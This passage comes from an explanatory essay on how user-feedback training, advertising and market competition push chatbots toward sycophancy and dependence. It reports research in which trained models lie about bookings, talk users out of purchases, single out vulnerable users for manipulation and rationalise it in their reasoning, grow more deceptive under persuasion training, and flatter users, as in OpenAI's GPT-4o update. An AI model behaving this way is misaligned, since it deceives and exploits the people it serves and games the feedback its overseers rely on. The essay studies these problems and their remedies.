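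Williams and colleagues then tried two remedies. In one, they mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. This barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations but improved scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and discard harmful ones before training. This often helped, though none of the four versions of the filter was clearly best. In one setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users would soon have discovered the lies but might never notice this tactic. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught much of the obvious harm, but the model still learned harmful behaviour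 from borderline conversations that passed.

The researchers also let a model reason in writing before it replied, after training it with a group of users of whom 10% were vulnerable. In its reasoning, the model nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes while describing how to manipulate that user. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its replies, but it suggests that developers should not be reassured by reasoning that sounds well-meaning.

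Simulated users cannot show how many real people would reward such replies, or how strongly. The researchers instructed the models that played the users, so they largely decided in advance what would earn a good rating. They concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. The conversations also lasted only one or two turns, so they left out what happens later, when a real customer finds at the airport that they have no ticket and might cancel the subscription.

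Williams and colleagues cite one study with real people, by Wen and others, which found that training models on evaluators' ratings led them to mislead those evaluators about factual and coding questions. This finding makes the general mechanism more credible, but not the exact behaviour in the therapy conversations.

A more recent training experiment found a much smaller effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, working at Meta, trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge instead of user ratings. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to favour flattery, such as supportiveness and empathy, and gave the judge written criteria for each. For each value, they trained one model with criteria that emphasised it and another with criteria that favoured its opposite.

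After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show these values agreed with users inappropriately in 39.9% of test conversations, compared with 36.9% for models trained to show the opposite values. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10. Criteria for 20 randomly chosen values raised this rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

Williams and colleagues' simulated users, in the earlier experiment, directly rewarded harmful replies, while Meta's judge rewarded good qualities that its criteria partly confused with agreement. For example, the criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". The comparison suggests that how quickly a model changes depends on how strongly its training signal favours bad behaviour. It also shows that a company can select for flattery without consulting users.

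### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of user feedback training going wrong in a major product. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version that won the A/B test was called HH internally. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and said it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway on April 25.

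Some users complained immediately. When one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In a fuller account a few days later, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, including changes to memory and data freshness, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although its guidelines for the model discouraged it.

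OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with a version that lacked only the new signal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams who investigated reached the simpler conclusion that they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. The accounts are compatible, and in both, user feedback is a likely cause, though perhaps not the only one.

OpenAI used people's reactions both to train the model and to decide whether to release it. If people like flattery, both steps favour it, so the A/B test was not an independent check on the training. The staff who tried the model judged it by a different standard and noticed the problem, but the company gave their doubts less weight than the test results. It has since said it will block a release over such doubts even when A/B tests look good.

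Public complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the absurdly flattering version within days. But the version it restored, known internally as GG, was also too flattering, though this was easier to miss. GG dated from late March, so it was probably the same update that Lopez suspects of setting off the Spiral Personas. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors.

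The harm may have fallen mainly on a few people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. News reports cannot show how often the chatbot caused the crisis. After the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but some of them would have been ill anyway. Harm to a group that small would hardly change an average rating. Still, GPT-4o seems to have flattered users generally, while Williams and colleagues' model singled out vulnerable ones.

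### User signals after the update

OpenAI kept using user feedback after the failure. GPT-5 validated users less and dealt better with signs of mental illness, but some people found it cold. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that in December, chief executive Sam Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". They report that this approach had considerably raised the number of daily users, and that Altman believed the company had dealt with its worst effects.

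*Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, says that ChatGPT showed users slightly different answers to the same question and that OpenAI trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of their choices. People inside the company credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025, although OpenAI later set its retirement for February 13, 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

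According to a Journal passage quoted in the blogger ziyunli's notes on *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, OpenAI called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO, and early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on it did not do appreciably better on the company's tests of science and reasoning.

This suggests that users mostly rewarded an answer's style. Style can matter a great deal, since a clear explanation is more useful than a muddled one. But if people came back more often to a model that was no better at science or reasoning, the rise in daily users is weak evidence that it helped them more.

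### How people rate conversations that may harm them

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of its chatbot Claude, gives some idea of which responses real users rate highly. The researchers used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations for ones that could leave people with false beliefs, replace their own moral judgements or lead them to act against their values. For example, Claude might confirm that someone was the victim of a conspiracy, declare a partner "toxic", or write every message that a user sent to a possible girlfriend. The system found a severe risk of false beliefs, the most common severe risk, in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

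They then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern was much the same within each subject area, such as relationships or code.

Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had actually acted against their values or adopted a moral judgement that wasn't their own. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude wrote and regretted it at once, with comments such as "it wasn't me". When users seemed to have actually adopted a false belief, ratings were still above average, and most of these users showed no sign of doubting the belief.

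The ratings are low partly because the system often identified these cases by the user's regret. Still, the contrast is consistent with people penalising harm only when they recognise it. A company that trained on these ratings would have some reason to avoid messages that backfire immediately, but none to avoid convincing someone of a conspiracy.

The study cannot show that users preferred the risky replies, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated franker ones. People rated whole conversations rather than single replies, and those who leave ratings may differ from other users. Many may also have given high ratings because they were grateful for real help in a conversation that the system flagged as risky.

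The researchers also tested whether Anthropic's training would encourage such replies. Instead of training directly on ratings, companies often use a preference model, which predicts which replies people would prefer. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into risky replies and generated 32 replies to each. A preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies then picked the best. Choosing from more replies did not make risky ones much more or less common.

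On these artificial prompts, the preference model did not prefer risky replies as strongly as the raw ratings might suggest, but it did not correct the problem either. A company that trains on preferences need not end up with a model as flattering as its users' ratings alone would produce.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Many researchers have blamed sycophancy on preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this by measuring sycophancy after each stage of training. They used SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. Each model had gone through pretraining and then fine-tuning on example answers before preference training.

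The three tests measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it shares an opinion the user expressed, and how often it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. The scores below are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

| Test | Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
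| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Shares the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Protects the user's self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of about four percentage points in those four. The average change across all nine was close to zero. Protection of the user's self-image rose sharply before preference training began. OLMo 3's largest late increase in agreeing with users' opinions came after preference training, from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which did not involve anyone's preferences.

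Yang and colleagues also searched the training data. In each model's internal numbers, they found a direction that made answers more sycophantic when strengthened, much as Kirk and colleagues did for warmth. They measured how strongly each dataset activated this direction. Fine-tuning and preference data scored about the same per example, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. For each model, the four highest-scoring datasets all came from fine-tuning.

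In all three model families, the answers marked as better in the preference data activated the sycophantic direction more than those marked as worse. Preference training therefore put some pressure on the models to flatter, even if that pressure often had little effect on the final model.

This is good evidence that a chatbot can become sycophantic without any training on its own users' reactions. It is weaker evidence about ChatGPT, because these three models learned from fixed datasets rather than from repeated rounds of feedback from their users. They are also much smaller than leading commercial models.

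Users' preferences may also have influenced training earlier. Other companies' models generated many of the fine-tuning examples, and those models had already gone through preference training. A new model that imitates them could learn the flattery that people rewarded in them. Yang and colleagues could not measure this because the companies do not publish how they trained those models.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI grader to compare the answers people preferred with those they rejected in three large datasets, distinguishing justified agreement from agreement with a claim that needed correcting. Most often, the preferred and rejected answers were equally agreeable. In HH-RLHF, for which Anthropic hired people to choose between answers, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points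 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values.

Much of this preference was harmless, because it was often strongest where users were right and deserved agreement. An important exception was invalid claims about moral or personal matters in Chatbot Arena, where the gap was 23.4 points in favour of the more agreeable answer. For the same kind of claim, the gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and people in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Of the three groups, Chatbot Arena's voters are probably the most like ordinary users rating a chatbot, and personal matters such as a quarrel with a sister are among those on which they seem to reward flattery most.

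The differences also show that the result depends on whom a company asks and how. Someone choosing an answer for herself may want comfort, while someone asked by researchers to consider different values may look for fairness.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found another source of sycophancy, which arises after training. They gave 14 models a short profile of the user directly before a message that invited undue agreement. With the profile, every model agreed inappropriately more often, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The profiles and messages were artificial, so these figures don't show how often this happens in practice. Still, a chatbot that remembers its users may flatter them more even if the company never trains on their ratings.

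The two studies make it unlikely that selection by users explains most sycophancy in chatbots. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a company that stopped collecting ratings could still release a sycophantic chatbot if it chose fine-tuning data full of flattering answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results suggest that preference data often rewards agreement for good reasons, and that users' influence is greatest on particular subjects.

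Neither result rules out a strong effect when a company repeatedly trains on its own users' reactions, as OpenAI did. Selection needs existing variation, and pretraining and fine-tuning produce plenty of flattering replies for users to reward. Suppose the chatbot in the family-quarrel example takes the user's side in 75% of conversations before anyone rates it. With the same small difference in ratings, it would reach 95% after ten rounds. Most of its flattery would have come from earlier training, but users' ratings would have removed most of the remaining frank advice.

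## Markets: who pays, who competes and who can leave

How hard a company trains its chatbot to please people depends partly on how it earns money, what rivals offer its users and how easily those users can leave.

### Ways of charging

Suppose, with invented figures, that each message costs a company one cent to answer. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and sends 300 messages leaves the company $17, while one who sends 1,500 leaves it $5. If the company instead gives the chatbot away and earns two cents a message from advertising, it makes $3 after costs from the user who sends 300 messages and $15 from the one who sends 1,500. Ending a reply with a hint that there is more to say, so that the user sends another message, therefore makes money on a free user but loses money on a subscriber, unless it makes her more likely to renew.

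A flat fee can therefore reward low use. The most profitable subscriber rarely uses the product but keeps paying for it. This gives the company a reason to help her by solving her problem in one message instead of ten. But the company also saves money if it sends her question to a weaker model, and it gains if she forgets that she is paying. A companion app that charges by the month has a further reason to make its users attached, since attached users renew. A flat fee works best for people who use a product often enough to judge it and would notice if it got worse.

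Developers who build on a company's models usually pay by how much text the models read and write, so the company earns more when an answer is long-winded or a coding agent needs five attempts. But these developers see the bill and can usually check whether the code runs, so they may switch from a wasteful model to a cheaper one.

Some companion apps sell gifts, outfits or extra messages one at a time, so a few heavy spenders may provide much of the revenue. If 2% of users account for half of all spending because they are dependent on the app, a company that reduced their dependence could lose up to half its income. If all users paid the same flat fee, it would lose at most 2%.

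An employer that pays for an AI tool can run tests that no single user could afford, and it gains if the tool makes its staff more productive. But the tool can also harm staff in ways that do not hurt the employer. An employer may not mind that a junior programmer never learns to work without AI, as long as the code gets written this quarter, and the programmer cannot cancel the contract.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

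OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT to adults in the United States on February 9, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), only people on the free version and on Go, a cheap subscription, see them. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports ads in 83 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 advertisers in late August. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion at the end of August. The rate was $2 billion before the holidays. By early December it had reached $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), though this followed the Cyber Monday sales and may not last.

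Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI's revenue was running at roughly $50 billion a year in November. Even $3 billion from advertising is only about 6% of that, so advertising cannot explain much of what OpenAI has done so far. But users of the free version pay OpenAI nothing, so ads may matter a good deal more for those users than for OpenAI's revenue as a whole.

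ChatGPT's ads appear below the answer with a label. OpenAI matches them to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads the user has responded to. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that uses several messages to work out what a person wants and runs an auction among advertisers. In a preliminary test of 50,000 prompts, the marketing firm SE Ranking found ads on 25% to 30% of commercial queries, about the same share as in Google's AI Mode (Kitson, 2026, *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*).

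In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads will not influence answers, that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and that it puts users' trust ahead of revenue. It also says it will keep ads away from health, mental health and politics. Keeping these promises would rule out the most obvious conflict of interest, in which a sponsor pays for a recommendation, but subtler ones would remain. A chatbot could create more places for ads by steering conversations towards shopping, without naming a sponsor, and a company can pursue more daily visits without trying to make each visit longer.

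In March, OpenAI said that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that people rarely dismissed them. This is some evidence that the ads don't annoy people, but only weak evidence that they don't influence answers, because users wouldn't lose trust over an influence they didn't notice.

Financial pressure may also make the promises harder to keep. Forlini reports that OpenAI's revenue had been flat for two months, about 20% below its internal target, and that the company expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. But a source told Forlini that OpenAI still had $130 billion, so it is not yet desperate for money.

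Models respond to sponsors when they can see the ads. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled drug ad raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. Some of those choices may have been medically reasonable, so the figure measures influence rather than harm. OpenAI's rules would keep ads away from such a question, but a model that searches the web may still read ads that the company didn't place.

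People may not notice when a chatbot's advertising influences them. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses* (Tang and Shin, 2026) discusses chatbots that advertise without disclosure. Many of the study's participants said the AI had affected their decisions, but people are poor judges of what influenced them, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

Some rivals have made a selling point of having no ads. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to keep ads out of its chatbot Claude and bought Super Bowl commercials that mocked chatbots that carry them. It also said it would explain its reasons if it changed its mind. The promise is easier for Anthropic than it would be for OpenAI, because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. Google seems to have changed its position. In January Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, said there were no plans for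 ads in the Gemini chatbot, but The Media Online's *Advertising is coming to AI chatbots* (2026) describes advertising as moving into both ChatGPT and Gemini.

### Several parasites in one host

A user who dislikes one chatbot can try a dozen others, but research on parasites gives a reason to doubt that this choice makes all chatbots behave better.

Suppose a mild strain takes one unit of food a day from its host and a harsh strain takes two. The host survives for 20 days if it loses one unit a day, 8 days if it loses two, 5 if it loses three, and 3.5 if it loses four. Alone in a host, the mild strain gets 20 units in total and the harsh strain gets 16, so taking less each day yields more food overall.

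Holding back stops being the better strategy when two strains share the host. A harsh strain gets ten units against a mild rival and seven against a harsh one, while a mild strain gets eight and five respectively, so each strain does better by being harsh whatever its rival does. But two harsh strains get only seven units each, while two mild ones would get eight each, and the host dies in less than half the time.

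Cressler and colleagues report that models generally predict this result when strains are unrelated and more virulent strains compete better. Some experiments support this prediction. In mice infected with several strains of malaria, the most virulent strain dominated. Water fleas infected with several strains of bacteria suffered about as much as they would have from the worst strain alone.

The prediction changes in three situations:

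- **Relatives share the host.** If both strains carry the same genes, the real choice is between eight units each and seven units each, and selection favours restraint.
- **The strains attack each other.** Some bacteria make poisons that kill their competitors. In several experiments, hosts with a mixture of such strains were less likely to die than hosts with one strain, presumably because the bacteria harmed one another.
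- **The harm takes teamwork.** Some bacteria release molecules that collect iron from the host, and any bacterium nearby can use the iron. In a mixed infection, cheats take the iron without making the molecules, so the bacteria as a whole grow less well and do less damage.

Free apps from different companies that compete for one woman's time in the evening resemble unrelated strains of a parasite in one host, so none of the companies has much reason to have its app suggest that she go to bed. A single company that owned all the apps would have more reason to let her sleep, much as related strains spare a shared host. But she would also have no other app to switch to, so she would gain only if the company had something to lose by exhausting her. Anthropic's commercials mildly attacked a competitor, but unlike the poisons bacteria use against each other, they also gave users some information.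 The iron-collecting molecules that bacteria release have no obvious counterpart among chatbots.

Users can choose their chatbots, whereas a host cannot choose its parasites. Companies that compete to be chosen are like cleaner fish, which first serve the clients that can go elsewhere. Whether this competition matters more than competition for users' time probably depends on the product. If someone compares three assistants and pays for one, the companies compete for her approval, but if she keeps six free companion apps on her phone, they compete for her time.

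### Competing to persuade

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how training language models to win over an audience affects them. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. The model wrote two versions of each text. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on the versions and chose one. The researchers then trained the model to write more like the winners. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

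Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for deception and other harms. The table gives the results for text feedback. A model that had learned nothing from training would win 50% of contests against its untrained version.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
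| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the researchers had told the models to be truthful. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts also rose for both models. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, a detail that was not in the product description. In a post about a bombing, it raised the number of deaths from 78 to 80.

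The paper's headline figures make the trade-off look clearer than it was. The paper reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from versions of Llama trained by different methods, and the election figures come from different models. The starting rates were also low, so a 14% rise in misleading sales pitches meant about one more misleading pitch in every 300.

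It is also unclear how much the deception helped the models win. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won almost no more contests, and Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. Training may have made the models' writing bolder in general, with some made-up claims as a by-product.

El and Zou also showed people pairs of sales pitches, and they preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, so the gains were not just an artefact of simulated audiences. But nobody in the experiment bought anything, so nobody could discover that the watch case wasn't silicone and leave a bad review. In a real market, such reviews would discourage lies about watch cases more than lies about distant bombings, which most readers never check.

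The AI in these experiments works for a seller and misleads the seller's customers, so the experiments do not show a model exploiting its own user. The same training would teach a model to exploit its user if the user were also the customer, as when a companion app tries to sell her an upgrade.

### When rivalry protects users

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reaches a much more hopeful conclusion, proving that a user can do nearly as well with several selfish AI companies as with one AI that cares only about her, if the companies' interests differ in the right way.

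In one example, a doctor consults AI models about prescriptions. Each drug maker sponsors a model whose objective rewards both the patient's recovery and prescriptions of the sponsor's drug. None of these models is trustworthy. But a prescription gained by one maker is lost by another, so if every relevant maker has a model, averaging the models' objectives cancels out the biases and leaves the patient's recovery.

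The general condition is that some weighted combination of the companies' interests comes close to the user's:

|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

Here u is the user's benefit from an outcome, U₁ to Uₖ are the k companies' benefits, the weights w are non-negative, c is a constant, and ε is the largest error over all outcomes. In one version of the model, the user evaluates every AI and then uses only the best. Collina and colleagues prove that, once no company can gain by changing its AI, her benefit is within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned AI would give her.

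Suppose the user is doing much worse than she would with a perfectly aligned AI. Any company could then win her over by offering that AI. If none does, each company must like the present outcome at least as well as the one the aligned AI would bring. The present outcome must then also score at least as well on a weighted combination of the companies' interests. But that combination nearly matches the user's own interest, so she cannot be doing much worse.

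Suppose a drug maker sponsors a model that doctors use, and the model recommends that maker's drug when a competitor's would be better. The competitor then has a reason to offer an honest model. If only the first maker sponsors a model, nothing corrects the model's bias.

The condition fails when all the companies want the same thing at the user's expense. If every company gains when she stays up talking, any weighted combination of their interests favours keeping her up, and no company gains by sending her to bed. Competition therefore protects users better against a bias towards one sponsor's drug than against flattery or overuse. Differences in how companies earn money also help, since a company that charges flat fees has less reason to prolong a conversation than one that sells ads.

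Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their model is highly stylised. It assumes that the user can work out how much each AI would benefit her, use it as well as possible and draw the right conclusions from what it tells her. It also assumes that all users want the same things, and that companies fix their models in advance and settle into a stable pattern that may be very hard to compute. One version allows for users who make random mistakes, under further conditions, but rating a flattering chatbot as more competent is not a random mistake.

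An experiment also tested whether the condition is realistic. A model judged ethical scenarios or rated films under 100 variants of an instruction, and its answers were combined using the weights that best matched a target. The weighted combination had about 52% less error than the best single variant for ethics and over 70% less for films. A simple average did worse than the best single variant for films, so the weights matter. The target for films was real people's average ratings, but for ethics it was the same model's judgments under the original instruction, which makes a match less impressive. In small simulated markets with up to six companies, adding a second company usually helped the user substantially.

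These results are consistent with El and Zou's, because competition rewards whatever buyers can observe. El and Zou's simulated audience could judge only how a message sounded, while the user in Collina and colleagues' paper knows what each AI is worth to her.

There are signs that this works for coding. Forlini describes an early tester who advised people to use a rival's model for coding instead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2. Forlini also reports that Google's latest model has been gaining share on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models. These developers can change models easily and see whether their programs run, so we can infer little from their behaviour about people who use one chatbot for advice and companionship.

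### What holds users in place

Competition helps people who can leave. In the subscription example, lock-in that mainly kept dissatisfied users from leaving made it profitable to exploit users more. Lock-in has several sources, some more benign than others.

Of the reasons users stay with a chatbot, stored memory is the least worrying. A chatbot that knows a user's job, her allergies and how she likes her letters written gives her better answers than a new one would, and she would lose that benefit by leaving. If rules let her take the memory with her, she would keep most of it. Habit is also easy to overcome once she has a reason to leave, though she may not look for one. Attachment is harder to overcome, because a rival cannot offer the same companion even if it has a copy of every conversation.

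A product that erodes its users' skills can look more valuable as it does more damage. Suppose a translator earns $100 a day on her own and $140 with AI. After a year of relying on it, she would earn only $70 without it. She would now pay up to $70 a day to keep the AI, although it has raised her earnings by only $40. If the company charged her $60, she would be right to keep paying, because she would be left with $80 a day rather than $70, but she would still be worse off than before she started using it. High renewal rates and high prices that people willingly pay are therefore weak evidence of benefit if the product has worsened their alternatives.

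Some acacia trees treat the ants that live on them in a similar way. The ants guard the tree and feed on its nectar, which contains no sucrose, the sugar found in most other nectars. Heil and colleagues (2014), in *Partner manipulation stabilises a horizontally transmitted mutualism*, found that the nectar also contains a protein that blocks the enzyme ants use to digest sucrose. A young worker has a working enzyme, but after her first meal from the tree she can no longer digest sucrose well, so she keeps feeding on the tree.

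Biologists regard the partnership between the ants and their tree as a mutualism, even though it looks like a trap. The ants get food and shelter, and because they depend on one tree, they do better when they defend it well. Here the host manipulates its symbiont, whereas our worry with AI is that the symbiont will manipulate its host. In both cases, making a partner dependent is compatible with benefiting it, so we have to measure the benefit separately.

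The Japanese oakblue butterfly is a more doubtful case. Its caterpillars secrete a sweet liquid for ants, which stay and protect them from predators. In *Lycaenid caterpillar secretions manipulate attendant ant behavior*, Hojo, Pierce and Tsuji (2015) found that ants that drank the liquid walked about less and were more likely to turn aggressive when the caterpillar pushed out a pair of tentacles. These ants also had less dopamine in their brains, and a drug that lowers dopamine made ants move less too. The researchers concluded that the liquid works partly by altering the ants' behaviour. They wrote that the relationship may be parasitic unless the food is worth more to the ants than the time they spend on guard. The fact that the ants stay is therefore not enough to show whether they benefit.

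### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025. Users protested, many of them under the slogan #keep4o, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. It later explained that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Other users described the loss as the death of a friend. Users protested again when OpenAI announced that it would permanently retire the model in February 2026.

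OpenAI's figure of 0.1% of users choosing GPT-4o each day is weak evidence that most people had moved on. The percentage is of all ChatGPT users, but only subscribers could still select the model, and they had to pick it from a menu. ChatGPT has so many users that 0.1% may also be hundreds of thousands of people.

Protest alone doesn't show whether users are loyal to a model or dependent on it. A novelist who had built her working methods around GPT-4o lost something useful, and perhaps an isolated man it had comforted did too. Someone whose delusions it had encouraged might have protested just as loudly. Protest isn't limited to flattering models either, since fans of GPT-5.6 also objected to its retirement. That August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a better test when he wrote that it is bad if someone wants to use ChatGPT less and feels unable to.

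The removal of GPT-4o could have supplied evidence about whether it had helped or harmed the people who relied on it. If they had mainly lost a benefit, they should have remained worse off until they found a good substitute. If they had been dependent on something harmful, they might have felt worse for a few weeks and then better than before, as people often do after giving up cigarettes. OpenAI could have surveyed heavy users before and after the withdrawal and compared them with subscribers who had used other models, but it has published no such comparison. Counting cancellations would not have answered the question, because a person may leave in anger over a real loss, or stay because the next model flatters them too.

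## Changing what training and testing reward

Developers decide which replies earn a reward in training and which versions pass their tests, so they can weaken the pressure towards flattery and dependence without waiting for competitors to change or users to become more discerning. Anthropic has warned that AI could come to exploit people's emotions for engagement or revenue because of its training or its maker's business incentives.

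### Rating advice after the outcome

A thumbs-up at the end of a conversation rewards a chatbot for raising the user's hopes, whether or not they come true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) tried to remove that reward by showing raters the outcome of the advice before they judged it. Waiting for real outcomes would have been slow, and bad advice could have hurt someone, so the researchers had a language model simulate both the users and the outcomes.

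In their main experiment the chatbot worked as a shop assistant. Training went as follows:

1. A simulated customer needs a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three televisions, but the customer can't.
2. The customer questions the chatbot, then buys one of the televisions or nothing.
3. The simulator reveals whether the purchase has the feature.
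4. The customer compares two such encounters and picks the better one.
5. The researchers adjust the chatbot's weights to make the preferred kind of advice more likely.

They used 10,000 of these comparisons. They also trained a chatbot in the usual way, which leaves out step 3.

The difference between the two ratings comes down to where the rater's picture of the world comes from:

immediate rating = average of U(s, a), with s drawn from the user's beliefs

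hindsight rating = average of U(s, a), with s drawn from the simulator

Here a is what the user does, s is the state of the world, such as which televisions have 8K, and U measures how well the action turns out. The chatbot can change the user's beliefs but not the simulator's, because the simulator doesn't receive the conversation.

Liang and colleagues scored a purchase without the needed feature as −1, no purchase as 0, and the cheapest suitable purchase as 1. Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and none of those on offer has 8K, but the chatbot claims that one does and she is 90% sure it is right. She expects a score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so her immediate rating is higher for the lie than for the truth, which would lead her to buy nothing and score 0. If she rates the chatbot in hindsight, knowing that the television lacks 8K, the lie scores −1, which is lower than the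 0 for the truth.

The experiments largely matched this prediction. Under the usual training, simulated customers became more satisfied while the value of their decisions fell below zero. Under training with hindsight ratings, both satisfaction and decision value rose. The researchers then had 200 people shop with the help of one chatbot or the other.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
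|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before learning the outcome. A company that compared them in an A/B test using those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the truthful one.

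Some of the improvement carried over to other subjects. On a general test of sycophancy, hindsight training on shopping alone lowered a model's score from 68.5% to 66.7%, while the usual training raised it to 70.0%.

But shopping for a television is an easy case. The participants were given a requirement and weren't spending their own money, and the simulator could look up the answer in a table. For a quarrel between sisters, a simulator would have no such table and would have to predict whether an apology would mend things. The language models that would make this prediction tend to side with the user.

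Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's mistakes do little harm because the chatbot cannot influence them. That lack of influence removes the reward for lying about an outcome, but the chatbot can still learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates. If the simulator wrongly predicts that people are happier after cutting off a difficult sister, hindsight training will reward advice to cut her off. The researchers accept that a simple simulation may not be enough when an outcome depends on a long chain of events.

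### When the outcome takes months

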